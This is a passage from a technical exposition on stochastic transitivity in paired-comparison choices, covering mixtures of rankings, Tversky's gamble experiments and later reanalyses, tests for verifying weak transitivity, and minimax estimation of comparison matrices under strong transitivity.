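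The two Paris trips are close because their values are correlated. On a day when the person fancies Paris, both trips look good, so most of the scatter cancels when the person compares them. If all three trips have the same scatter and the value of the Rome trip is independent of the other two, the distances in the table correspond to a correlation of 0.9975 between the Paris trips.

SST can also fail without correlation. Suppose a, b and c have average impressions of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.05 and 1. Then a beats b 92% of the time, so SST would require a to beat c at least 92% of the time. But a beats c only 58% of the time, because c's impression varies so much.

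He and Natenzon list several more members of the family. In the nested logit model, which economists use to study demand, the analyst sorts the options into groups. The distance between two options is 1 if they are in different groups and some smaller number, set for each group, if they are in the same one. With a logistic link and a distance of 0.025 between the two Paris trips, the trip with the bonus is chosen over plain Paris with probability 0.98 and over Rome with probability 0.52.

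Elimination by aspects, which Tversky developed in 1972, looks quite different. Each option is a set of features with weights, and only the features that the two options do not share affect the choice:

P(a,b) = (weight of features only a has) / (weight of features only one of the two has)

Paris with the bonus has every feature of plain Paris plus the bonus, so it is always chosen over plain Paris. Suppose Paris and Rome share no features and each have a total feature weight of 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. Then Paris with the bonus is chosen over Rome with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52. Here u is the total weight of an option's features, and d is the total weight of the features that the two options don't share.

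### Dice

All the normal models above belong to a broader class, the random utility models. Each option gets a random value, and the option with the higher value wins. If nothing restricts the distribution of these values, not even WST has to hold. Three dice are enough to show this. Each has three equally likely numbers:

- Die A: 2, 4, 9
- Die B: 1, 6, 8
- Die C: 3, 5, 7

A is higher than B in five of the nine ways they can land: 2 beats 1, 4 beats 1, and 9 beats all three of B's numbers. So A beats B with probability 5/9. B beats C and C beats A with the same probability, which completes a cycle.

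The rolls are independent and all three dice average 5, so neither correlation nor a difference in averages explains the cycle. One die is the favourite over another if it rolls higher more than half the time, which depends on the median of the difference between their rolls. Median differences, unlike average differences, need not add up along a chain of options, so a cycle is possible. For independent normal values, the median of each difference equals its average, so the option with the higher average is always the favourite and no cycle can occur.

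### Mixtures of rankings

Every random utility model without ties is a mixture of rankings. Each draw of the values puts the options in some order, which is the same as drawing a ranking at random. Conversely, a population of people with different rankings is a random utility model, because one can draw a person at random and use the positions in that person's ranking as values. The three-rankings population described earlier is therefore a random utility model with a cycle.

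Mixtures of rankings must satisfy a condition of their own, the triangle inequality for probabilities:

P(a,c) ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c)

Any ranking with a above c must also have a above b or b above c, because otherwise c would be above b and b above a. The share of rankings with a above c therefore cannot exceed the sum of the shares for the other two pairs, so P(a,c) ≤ P(a,b) + P(b,c). Equivalently, P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) is between 1 and 2. The upper limit gives the earlier bound of 2/3 for pooled rankings.

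For three options, P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(c,a) can be plotted as a point in a cube with sides of length 1. At the corners all three probabilities are 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners are rankings and the other two are loops. A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners, so the possible mixtures fill the cube except for a slice at each loop corner. Together the two slices take up a third of the cube. WST rules out a small cube with sides of length 1/2 at each loop corner, and together these take up a quarter of the volume. Neither of the remaining regions contains the other.

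Mixtures fill a region called the linear ordering polytope. With n options, it has one corner for each of the n! rankings and lies in a space of n(n−1)/2 dimensions. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that the triangle inequalities describe it completely for up to five options, together with the requirements that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and that P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. Five options need only 20 triangle inequalities. For six or more options, the triangle inequalities are necessary but not sufficient. A complete description takes 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. Good algorithms can check whether a particular matrix lies inside the polytope without using the full list.

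MST implies the triangle inequality. Under MST, any three options can be labeled a, b and c, from highest ranked to lowest, so that P(a,b), P(b,c) and P(a,c) are all at least 1/2. The sum P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) is then at least 1, because each of the first two terms is at least 1/2. The sum also equals 1 + P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c). By MST, P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c), so the sum is at most 1 plus the larger of them, which is at most 2.

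Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) does not imply that choice probabilities can come from a population in which each person ranks the options. Let P(a,b) = 0.9, P(b,c) = 0.9 and P(a,c) = 0.6. WST holds, and the majority ranking is a, b, c. In such a population, 90% of people would have to rank a above b. Anyone who does so must also rank a above c or c above b. Only 60% rank a above c and only 10% rank c above b, so at most 70% can rank a above b.

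It follows that with up to five options, every matrix that satisfies MST could come from a population of people with consistent rankings. This is not true with six options, for which He and Natenzon adapt a counterexample from de Souza (1983). Options 1 and 2 always beat 3, option 4 always beats 5 and 6, option 1 always beats 6, and option 2 always beats 5. Every other pair is nearly even, with the lower number slightly ahead, and the probabilities satisfy MST. A ranking that respects the certain wins can include at most one of three events: 3 ranks above 4, 6 ranks above 2, or 5 ranks above 1. For example, if 3 is above 4, then 2 is above 3 and 4 is above 6, so 2 is above 6. The probabilities of these events should therefore add up to at most 1, but in one version of the example they are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.47, which add up to 1.45.

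### Forty-two relaxations of Case V

Morrison (1963), in *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, relaxed the assumptions of Thurstone's Case V to obtain forty-two models, each of which represents an option by a probability distribution along a single dimension. He worked out which of nine testable conditions each model implies, and found that most of the models do not imply stochastic transitivity. Morrison suggested that researchers test WST jointly with the triangle inequality instead of testing it alone. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* goes further and recommends giving up WST as a model of one person's transitive preferences, because a person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can produce a cycle without holding an intransitive preference.

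The right condition depends on the question. A cycle in the probabilities, whatever its cause, is an obstacle to publishing one ranking of the options. The triangle inequality is the better test of whether each choice came from a consistent ranking.

Morrison also warned that many loops in the observed choices are not enough to reject any of the nine conditions, unless the experimenter can predict which options will produce the violations. A judge who flips a coin for every pair satisfies SST, yet about a quarter of that judge's triplets will form loops. When there are many options, no set of choices can contain a much larger share of loops than that.

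## Tests of transitivity in human choices

By the late 1960s, researchers had tested whether people's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST) in at least seven studies and had found no significant violation. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) thought that experimenters were unlikely to find cycles unless they knew where to look. He therefore started from a choice rule that can produce cycles and designed options that would lead people using that rule to choose in cycles.

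### Tversky's experiments

People can make intransitive choices when they ignore small differences on the most important attribute and decide by another attribute instead. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' scores differ by 3 points or less, she picks the more experienced one. Three candidates have scores of 120, 123 and 126, and those with lower scores have more experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but she prefers the third to the first because the third's score is 6 points higher.

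His first experiment used five gambles, each with a single prize:

| gamble | chance of winning | prize | expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and choose the larger prize, but to choose the gamble with the better chance when the difference was larger.

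He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by offering them each neighbouring pair, and the pair a and e, three times. Eight students preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferred e to a. Those eight came back for five weekly sessions. In each session they chose between every two gambles four times, for a total of 20 choices per pair. He mixed in choices between irrelevant gambles to make earlier answers hard to remember. At the end of each session, the student played one of the chosen gambles for real money.

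Here is how often participant 1 chose the gamble on the left:

| | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

This student chose the option with the larger prize in every neighbouring pair at least 75% of the time, yet chose option e over option a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students violated WST in their observed proportions, always in the predicted direction. In an interview afterwards, one of them described the rule almost exactly, but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices.

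Because Tversky selected the students, the experiment can't show how common cycles are, and he didn't claim that it could. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. He gave 36 other students a short version with three sets of gambles. The predicted pattern appeared in 13 students with the original set, 6 when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, and 8 when he shrank the steps in the prizes instead.

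In the second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky kept 15 of 36 students and gave each a set of five applicants spaced to match the threshold that the student's earlier choices implied. About 31% of the triplets in their choices were intransitive, compared with an expected 20% under WST and 30% under the rule. This evidence is weaker than the gamble evidence because each student saw each pair only three times.

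Ignoring small differences is an extreme case of a more general way of choosing, which Tversky called the additive difference model. A person compares two options one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. The person prefers a to b when

φ₁(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(a) − uₙ(b)) > 0

where uᵢ gives an option's value on attribute i, and φᵢ is an increasing function with φᵢ(−x) = −φᵢ(x). Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, this model guarantees transitivity only if every φᵢ is linear, in which case each option simply has a total score. Someone who gives large differences more than proportional weight will therefore have a cycle somewhere, even without ignoring anything. If a link function turns the sum into a probability, the same theorem makes WST and strong stochastic transitivity (SST) equivalent within this model.

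Later work gives less support to the lexicographic semiorder rule. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests on risky choices and found few people whose choices fit any version of it.

### Why inequalities need a different test

To test WST, Tversky compared two likelihoods for each student. He calculated the first with all ten probabilities equal to the observed proportions, and the second with each proportion that conflicted with WST replaced by 1/2. He then compared twice the logarithm of their ratio with a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each replacement, and rejected WST at the 5% level for five of the eight students.

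The usual chi-square theory doesn't apply because WST consists of inequalities. In the simplest case, the hypothesis is P(a,b) ≥ 1/2 and the true value is exactly 1/2. In about half of all samples, people choose a more than half the time, so the hypothesis fits perfectly and the statistic is zero. In the other half, the best-fitting value the hypothesis allows is 1/2, and the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The 5% critical value is therefore 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84.

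With several inequalities, the distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-squares with different degrees of freedom, called a chi-bar-square distribution. The weights depend on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting point. This shape is complicated for WST because the permitted region combines a separate region for each ranking of the options, and these regions meet where probabilities equal 1/2.

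Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober report in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 with the correct distribution and found that only one of the violations remained significant. Few people noticed the reanalysis, which received fewer than 25 citations in the following two decades or so, compared with over 600 for Tversky's paper.

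Tversky's published proportions also reveal a simpler problem with his analysis. The likelihood under WST should come from the ranking that fits best, but his sometimes did not. Participant 4 had the largest statistic, 15.94. Tversky's value comes from replacing P(b,c) = 0.65, P(c,d) = 0.70 and P(d,e) = 0.85 with 1/2, because these three proportions conflict with the ranking e, d, c, b, a. But the ranking c, d, e, b, a conflicts with only two proportions, P(b,c) = 0.65 and P(e,c) = 0.60, and both are close to 1/2. Replacing those instead gives a statistic of about 2.6, which is far from significant. Tversky described his test as very conservative, but for this participant it overstated the evidence against WST.

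A method that uses only the majority choice in each pair can mistake evenly matched options for intransitive preferences. Suppose a judge compares three options two at a time and flips a fair coin for every choice. WST holds, but if the number of choices per pair is odd, the three observed majorities form a cycle in a quarter of experiments on average. Collecting more choices doesn't make these cycles rarer, but it does bring the observed proportions closer to 1/2, which a proper test takes into account.

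### One person with several rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues also raised a more basic objection that would hold even if we knew the probabilities exactly. They imagine a professor who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance changes daily. Over a term, she picks the first place over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each two-thirds of the time. This is the same cycle as in the population with three rankings, but it comes from one person whose preferences are transitive on every occasion.

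They therefore propose modeling a person as a mixture of rankings. The person's ranking can change from moment to moment, with any probabilities, but the person always chooses the option ranked higher at that moment. For up to five options, one can test this model with the triangle inequalities, which require P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) to be at most 2 for every three options taken in either direction.

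They applied this test, with the correct chi-bar-square distributions, to several collections of data:

| data | significant violations at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Tversky's eight selected students | 1 |
| 107 data sets that pool many people | 4 |
| their own 18 unselected students, each with three sets of gambles | 2 of 54, both from one student |

Their own experiment used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 20 choices per pair in each set. The results are about what chance would produce if the mixture model were true, although one more of Tversky's students had a p-value that rounds to 0.05. The 107 pooled data sets are weak evidence about individuals, because pooled choices from people with different tastes would fit the model even if no one ever changed their ranking.

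Counting violations is a poor way to measure intransitivity. Tversky's participant 1 broke six triangle inequalities but had a higher p-value (0.34) than participant 5, who broke only one (0.20). Counting loops is no better. Regenwetter and colleagues consider someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 over 2, their preferences contain one loop of three, but if they instead prefer 0 over 101, their preferences contain 100 such loops.

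Comparing the number of loops with chance doesn't solve the problem. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* points out that a person who flips a coin for every pair would pass as transitive, although nearly every set of their answers contains a loop when there are many options. Another common test checks whether the loop that a theory predicts occurs more often than its reverse, but the predicted loop can pass this test even if it hardly ever occurs.

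### Is the mixture model too permissive?

The mixture model is strict by one measure, the share of possible comparison matrices it permits. Five options form ten pairs, so the majorities can fall in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of these agree with a ranking. WST therefore permits about 12% of all matrices, and Regenwetter and colleagues note that the mixture model permits a smaller share. To check the power of their test, they drew 1,000 matrices at random from outside the region the model permits and simulated 20 choices per pair from each. The test correctly rejected the model in 76.6% of cases.

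But a matrix drawn at random usually looks nothing like a noisy version of Tversky's cycle, and the model is much more lenient towards that. Suppose a person has each of these five rankings a fifth of the time:

- a, b, c, d, e
- b, c, d, e, a
- c, d, e, a, b
- d, e, a, b, c
- e, a, b, c, d

Then a beats b 80% of the time, because only the second ranking puts b above a. Likewise, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e and e beats a, each 80% of the time. The model therefore permits a loop of five with a large majority at every step. Participant 1's majorities in this loop averaged 82%, which 20 choices per pair can't reliably distinguish from 80%. The model also doesn't require its rankings to make sense for the gambles. The third ranking, for example, puts the middle gamble first and one of its neighbours last.

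No amount of data on separate pairs can establish that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose that a person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a two-thirds of the time, and has the opposite three preferences the rest of the time. This person's preferences are never transitive, but the three probabilities are 2/3, the same as for the professor. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, and argue for the transitive model because it is simpler.

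One could tell these two people apart by which answers occur together. On any one day, the professor's three answers never form a loop, while the other person's always do. This is difficult because, as *Testing transitivity* explains, a model of complete sets of answers about five gambles has 1,023 free parameters. Treating the answers to different pairs as independent leaves only 10, and experimenters insert irrelevant choices to make this independence plausible. Independence fails if a person keeps the same ranking for a whole session, because the answers in that session are then correlated.

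Mistakes can also make transitive preferences look intransitive. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) describe a person who always ranks a above b above c, but makes a mistake 5% of the time on neighbouring options and 25% of the time on a and c. Then P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) = 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15, which violates the triangle inequality, though WST holds and the preferences never change. A violation of the triangle inequality therefore rules out error-free mixtures of rankings, but doesn't prove that anyone has intransitive preferences.

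This problem has kept the dispute going. *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018) found evidence of cyclic preferences using both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that Michael Birnbaum replied with models that could explain the same choices by combining changing preferences with mistakes. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations in which people trade attributes off against each other with explanations in which they do not.

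Another difficulty is that these experiments usually require people to choose even when they have no preference. Someone may prefer a to c but have no preference between a and b or between b and c. Their one strict preference is transitive, but if forced to choose on the other pairs, they may pick b over a and c over b, which completes a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore say that rejecting their model would be evidence against complete rankings, not necessarily against transitivity. They recommend letting people say that they are indifferent.

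### Using response times to separate noise from preference

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the speed of choices to separate preferences from noise. They assume that each time a person chooses between a and b, they feel a momentary strength of preference, which is positive if it favours a and negative if it favours b. The person chooses the favoured option, and chooses faster when the momentary preference is stronger. The underlying preference is the average of these momentary strengths.

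The option a person chooses most often doesn't always match their average preference. For example, a person might favour c slightly on two occasions out of three and a strongly on the third, so that they favour a on average. Their choices of a should then be faster than their choices of c. Response times can therefore reveal the average preference when the majority of choices is misleading.

Write F(t | a) for the share of the choices of a that the person makes within t seconds, and F(t | b) for the same share for b. The data reveal that the person likes a at least as much as b if, for every t,

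P(a,b) × F(t | a) ≥ P(b,a) × F(t | b)

In words, the person chooses a at least as often as b within any time limit. Since faster choices reflect stronger preferences, each time limit corresponds to some minimum strength, and preferences at least that strong must favour a at least as often as they favour b. If this is true for every minimum strength, the average preference can't favour b. This conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how strength determines speed, or on whether the noise is symmetric.

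Alós-Ferrer and colleagues looked for nontransitive cycles in two existing data sets of repeated choices between lotteries. They counted only loops of options for which the method revealed every preference, which excluded any loop containing a pair with inconclusive response times. Of these loops, 19% in one data set and 14% in the other were genuinely nontransitive. These are percentages of loops, not of people or choices. The most frequent cycles involved chains of small changes, as Tversky's did, but could run in the opposite direction. For example, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the lottery they started with.

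According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles, even if the preferences change from one occasion to the next. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people decide faster when the options are further apart in value. If the professor took the same time over every decision, she would choose the first place over the second twice as often as the reverse within any time limit, and likewise around the loop, so the method would report a genuine cycle. Under the assumption, her times should vary, because within any ranking the gap between the best and worst places is larger than the gap between neighbours. The assumption is reasonable and has much evidence behind it. Even so, the study gives stronger evidence of cycles in average preferences than of cycles in what a person wants at a single moment.

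### Strong transitivity, similarity and pooled data

SST is more demanding, but it has held up better than one might expect. The economists Parker Ballinger and Nathaniel Wilcox reported in 1997 that SST usually held in their data where particular parametric forms failed. This conflicts less with the Paris and Rome example than it seems to. Bradley–Terry predicts an exact probability for a against c from the other two pairs, while SST gives only a lower limit, so data can reject Bradley–Terry without rejecting SST. Violations caused by similarity are also easiest to find with options like those three trips. An experiment without such options may find that SST holds, but that is little evidence that it would hold with them.

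Researchers often don't have enough choices from each person and pool people instead, which creates another explanation for failures of SST. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. SST requires the last figure to be at least 84%. One might conclude that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But the following population produces the same figures, even though each person has a fixed ranking and never makes a mistake:

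| share of people | first | second | third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | fruit snacks | M&M's |

Si develops a test of whether pooled probabilities could be an average over people who each satisfy a given model. The test measures the distance from the observed proportions to the region of possible averages. The edges and corners of that region cause the same kind of boundary problem as before, and a standard bootstrap fails there, so Si uses a method that is valid wherever the true probabilities lie.

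Si applied the test to the snack choices and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the failures of SST better than difficulty of comparison did. The model that allowed only for differences between people fitted more of the real data and less of the randomly generated data, so its better fit didn't come from greater flexibility.

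Even perfect pooled data on up to five options can't show that individuals satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) but violate SST. With so few options, every matrix that satisfies MST is a mixture of rankings, and a person who always follows one ranking satisfies SST. Any average over people who satisfy only MST could therefore also have come from people who all satisfy SST. Detecting a similarity effect of the Paris and Rome kind requires repeated choices from the same person, or outside information about people's preferences.

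### Verifying weak stochastic transitivity

The usual test takes weak stochastic transitivity (WST) as its null hypothesis, so a failure to reject may only mean that there is too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, September 2026) instead takes as its null hypothesis that WST fails for at least one set of three options, so rejecting it gives positive evidence for WST.

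The test assumes n independent comparisons of every pair. For every three options, there are two possible loops, one in each direction. For each loop, one takes the pairs whose observed majority goes against it and adds up

D = 2n × (p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)))

where p is the observed proportion for such a pair. D is zero for an even split and grows as the result becomes more lopsided. The test statistic T is the smallest total over all loops, so it measures how strongly the data contradict the loop that fits them best. For large samples, T must exceed 4.23 to verify WST at the 5% level.

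Suppose each pair is compared 100 times, and a beats b, b beats c and a beats c 60 times each. The loop in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a conflicts only with the result for a and c, so its total is 4.03. The opposite loop conflicts with the other two results, so its total is 8.05. T is therefore 4.03, which is just too small to verify WST. If a had beaten c 61 times, T would be 4.88, which is large enough. The usual test can't distinguish these cases, because both sets of results fit WST perfectly.

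The critical value comes from the worst case, in which a ties with b, b ties with c, and a always beats c. This is the judge who can't notice small differences. WST fails, but chance results on the two even pairs can make it look as if a, b, c is a clear ranking. Each even pair adds to the evidence against the nearest loop in about half of all samples. The probability that T exceeds a critical value k is therefore approximately

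1/2 × P(χ²₁ > k) + 1/4 × P(χ²₂ > k)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ are chi-square variables with one and two degrees of freedom. Setting this to 5% gives 4.23. Toyoda proves that the same value works for any number of options. Adding options can only add loops to the minimum, so it can't make T larger.

An earlier test by Björn Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021) assumes that every probability differs from 1/2 by more than a margin the user chooses. In Toyoda's worst-case simulations, its false verification rate grew with the sample size and rose well above 5%, while the new test's rate stayed close to 5%. When the older test's assumption held and preferences were weak, with every favourite winning 55% of the time, it generally verified WST more often than the new test. At 65%, the new test needed fewer comparisons, especially with 15 options.

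Toyoda leaves open how to build a similar test for SST, and how to handle data in which some pairs have few comparisons or none. Even when every pair has been compared, verification takes more data than the classic experiments collected. With 20 choices per pair, a result of 14 to 6 contributes 3.29 to T and a result of 15 to 5 contributes 5.23. Verifying WST would therefore require a person to choose the best of any three gambles over the worst at least 15 times out of 20.

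## Estimating a comparison matrix under strong stochastic transitivity

Psychologists can ask one person to make the same choice 20 times because they use only five gambles. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs, and a researcher often won't have even one result for each. A single result is weak evidence about P(a,b). But if strong stochastic transitivity (SST) holds, results from other pairs also help estimate P(a,b), and Shah and colleagues worked out by how much.

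### The estimation problem

Suppose that n options each meet every other option once, and that the results are independent. From these n(n−1)/2 wins and losses, a statistician has to produce an estimate Q(a,b) of every probability in the comparison matrix. The error is the average squared difference over all entries:

error = (1/n²) × sum over all a and b of (Q(a,b) − P(a,b))²

An error of 0.01 means the estimates are typically off by about 0.1. Since the results are random, we take the expected value of this error. A method's worst case is the matrix in the permitted class that gives it the largest expected error. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error any method can achieve, and the minimax rate is how fast it falls as n grows.

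If we assume nothing about the matrix, the result for one pair gives no information about any other pair. The best rule is to estimate a win probability of 3/4 for the winner of each pair and 1/4 for the loser. Its expected squared error is 1/16 whatever the true probability, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case error. Adding options doesn't reduce this error, because each new result comes with a new unknown probability.

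### Where a single-score model goes wrong

A single-score model avoids this problem by describing the whole matrix with n − 1 numbers. SST leaves much more room, and the difference is large enough to matter, as one can see by extending the earlier example of the four cars, whose buyers care about both comfort and fuel economy. Replace each car with a group of n/4 identical cars:

| | group 1 | group 2 | group 3 | group 4 |
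|---|---|---|---|---|
| group 1 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| group 2 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| group 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| group 4 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

This matrix satisfies SST, but no single-score model comes close to it. For the same reason as with the four cars, a single-score fit must close either the gap between 6/8 and 5/8 or the gap between 7/8 and 8/8. Closing a gap of 1/8 adds at least 2 × (1/16)² = 1/128 to the squared error, which is the result of moving both probabilities by 1/16. The same bound holds for every set of four cars with one from each group. Averaged over the whole matrix, the error is at least 1/1024 for every link function and every n.

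More data can't reduce this error, because it doesn't come from noise. Shah and colleagues simulated results from a matrix of this kind and fitted Thurstone's Case V. The error levelled off as n grew, while the error of singular value thresholding, a method that doesn't assume scores, kept falling towards zero. The same happened when every favourite won 90% of the time. A single score can't give the same probability to two close rivals as to the best and worst options, even though this pattern involves no second factor like fuel economy. Thurstone's model did well on data from a Bradley–Terry model, as expected, since the two formulas are so similar.

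If each entry of the four-group matrix is changed by up to 1/32 while preserving SST, the error of every single-score fit still stays above a constant. However, a minimum error of 1/1024 means being off by only about 3 percentage points. With 100 fairly even options, noise alone gives a Bradley–Terry fit an error of about 0.005, which is five times as large. The misfit could be larger than this minimum, but a wrong single-score model may still be a reasonable choice for a small number of options.

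### The minimax rate

Shah and colleagues' main theorem is that there are positive constants c and C such that, for every n,

c/n ≤ minimax error under SST ≤ C × log²(n)/n

For a single-score model with a known link function, such as Bradley–Terry with bounded scores, the minimax error is of order 1/n. Allowing every SST matrix therefore raises the error by at most a factor of order log²(n), even though the class is much larger.

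The logarithm is not negligible in practice:

| n | 1/n | log²(n)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0085 |

These figures show only how the error scales with n, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants. The theorem is mainly useful for large n. With 100 options, the upper bound improves on the 1/16 achievable without any assumption only if C is below 0.3.

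### Why the error can't fall faster than 1/n

For the lower bound, suppose the statistician already knows the ranking and knows that each option always beats every option two or more places below it. Only the probabilities for the n − 1 pairs of neighbours are unknown, and each can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, whatever the others are. The matrix stays sorted because each of these entries has 1/2 to its left and below it, and 1 (or the edge of the table) to its right and above it.

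The statistician sees each of these pairs once, and one result isn't enough to tell a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. The worst-case squared error in each of the n − 1 entries therefore doesn't shrink as n grows. This makes the total error proportional to n, and dividing it by the n² entries of the matrix gives an average error proportional to 1/n.

Most of these matrices don't fit any single-score model, so Shah and colleagues needed a different proof for that class. The rate is easy to understand for a single-score model, where each option has one unknown score and n − 1 results, so the squared error in its score is of order 1/n.

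### The least-squares estimator

The upper bound comes from the least-squares estimator. It takes the table of results, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and finds the SST matrix with the smallest total squared difference from it. For a given ranking, the SST matrices consistent with it form a convex set, so finding the closest one is a routine computation. But the ranking is unknown, and there are n! possible rankings of n options. Trying them all is feasible for 10 options, which have 3.6 million rankings, but not for 20, which have over 10¹⁸. Shah and colleagues didn't know of an efficient way to compute the estimator and suspected there isn't one.

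Here is how it works with three options. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Under the ranking a, b, c, SST requires P(a,c) to be at least as large as P(a,b) and P(b,c), but a lost to c. The best the estimator can do is to pool the three results. The higher-ranked option won two of them, so it assigns each pair a probability of 2/3, and the squared differences add up to 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 2/3. Under the ranking c, b, a, it can let c always beat a and make the other two pairs even, for a total of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Least squares therefore prefers c, b, a, although this ranking agrees with only one of the three results. (Two other rankings do equally well by symmetry.)

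The estimate is poor with three options, but pooling works well with many, because neighbouring entries in a sorted matrix are usually similar. Suppose we know the ranking and the probabilities change evenly across the matrix. Each row has n entries and rises by at most 1 in total, so the probabilities within a √n by √n block differ by roughly 1/√n, which contributes a squared error of about 1/n. Averaging the n results in the block reduces the squared error from noise to at most 1/(4n), so both errors are of order 1/n. With 10,000 options, each block is 100 by 100 and we average 10,000 results. Real probabilities may jump instead of changing evenly, but least squares pools results according to the data, and the theorem covers those matrices too.

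### Why monotonicity makes the class manageable

The least-squares estimate is chosen from so many matrices that it could fit the noise. It is at least as close to the results as the true matrix is, so it can be far from the true matrix only if the noise resembles the difference between two SST matrices. The probability of this depends on how many substantially different SST matrices there are.

Suppose we round every entry to one of ten values and count the bits needed to record the matrix. In a sorted matrix, nine boundaries separate the ten values. Each boundary is a staircase of at most 2n steps sideways or down, so 18n bits are enough for all nine. If the ranking is unknown, we also need enough bits to specify one of n! rankings. If the entries follow no order, each pair needs its own 3.3 bits.

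| | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| bits for a sorted matrix | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| bits for the ranking | 525 | 8,530 |
| bits for an unrestricted matrix | 16,400 | 1,660,000 |
| results available | 4,950 | 499,500 |

For an SST matrix on n items, the number of bits needed for the ranking grows like n log(n), while the number of comparison results grows like n². The ratio of bits to results is therefore of order log(n)/n, which is close to the minimax rate. For an unrestricted matrix, there are never enough results to estimate the entries.

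The actual proof uses a sharper bound from Gao and Wellner (2008), *Entropy Estimate For High Dimensional Monotonic Functions*, on how many functions are needed to approximate every bounded monotone function. The approximation only has to be good on average, and for a fixed average accuracy, the number of sorted matrices needed doesn't grow with n.

Knowing the ranking in advance would barely improve the rate. Mao, Pananjady and Wainwright (2018) note in *Towards Optimal Estimation of Bivariate Isotonic Matrices with Unknown Permutations* that the minimax rate for sorted matrices with a known order is already 1/n up to logarithmic factors. In their review *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, Carpentier and Verzelen (2025) describe the best possible error for the matrix as on the order of the error from getting the ranking wrong plus the error that would remain if the ranking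 were known.

An accurate estimate of the matrix also gives a useful ranking. Suppose the estimate satisfies SST, and we rearrange the true matrix according to the estimated ranking. Shah and colleagues prove that the average squared change in the entries is at most four times the error of the estimate. The ranking may still swap two options with nearly identical rows, but this hardly changes the matrix.

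### Moderate and weak transitivity are not enough

Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) is almost useless for this estimation problem, even though it allows for similarity between options and rules out cycles. Shah and colleagues prove that under MST, no method has a worst-case error that goes to zero as n grows. The same is true under weak stochastic transitivity (WST), which permits even more matrices.

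To see why, suppose the options are split into a top half and a bottom half. Two options from the same half each win with probability 1/2. An option from the top half beats one from the bottom half with some probability above 1/2, which can differ from pair to pair. Now suppose P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2. If a is in the top half and c is in the bottom half, then b shares a half with one of them, so P(a,b) or P(b,c) is exactly 1/2. MST then requires only that P(a,c) be at least 1/2, which it is. If a and c are in the same half, b must be in that half too, and all three probabilities are 1/2.

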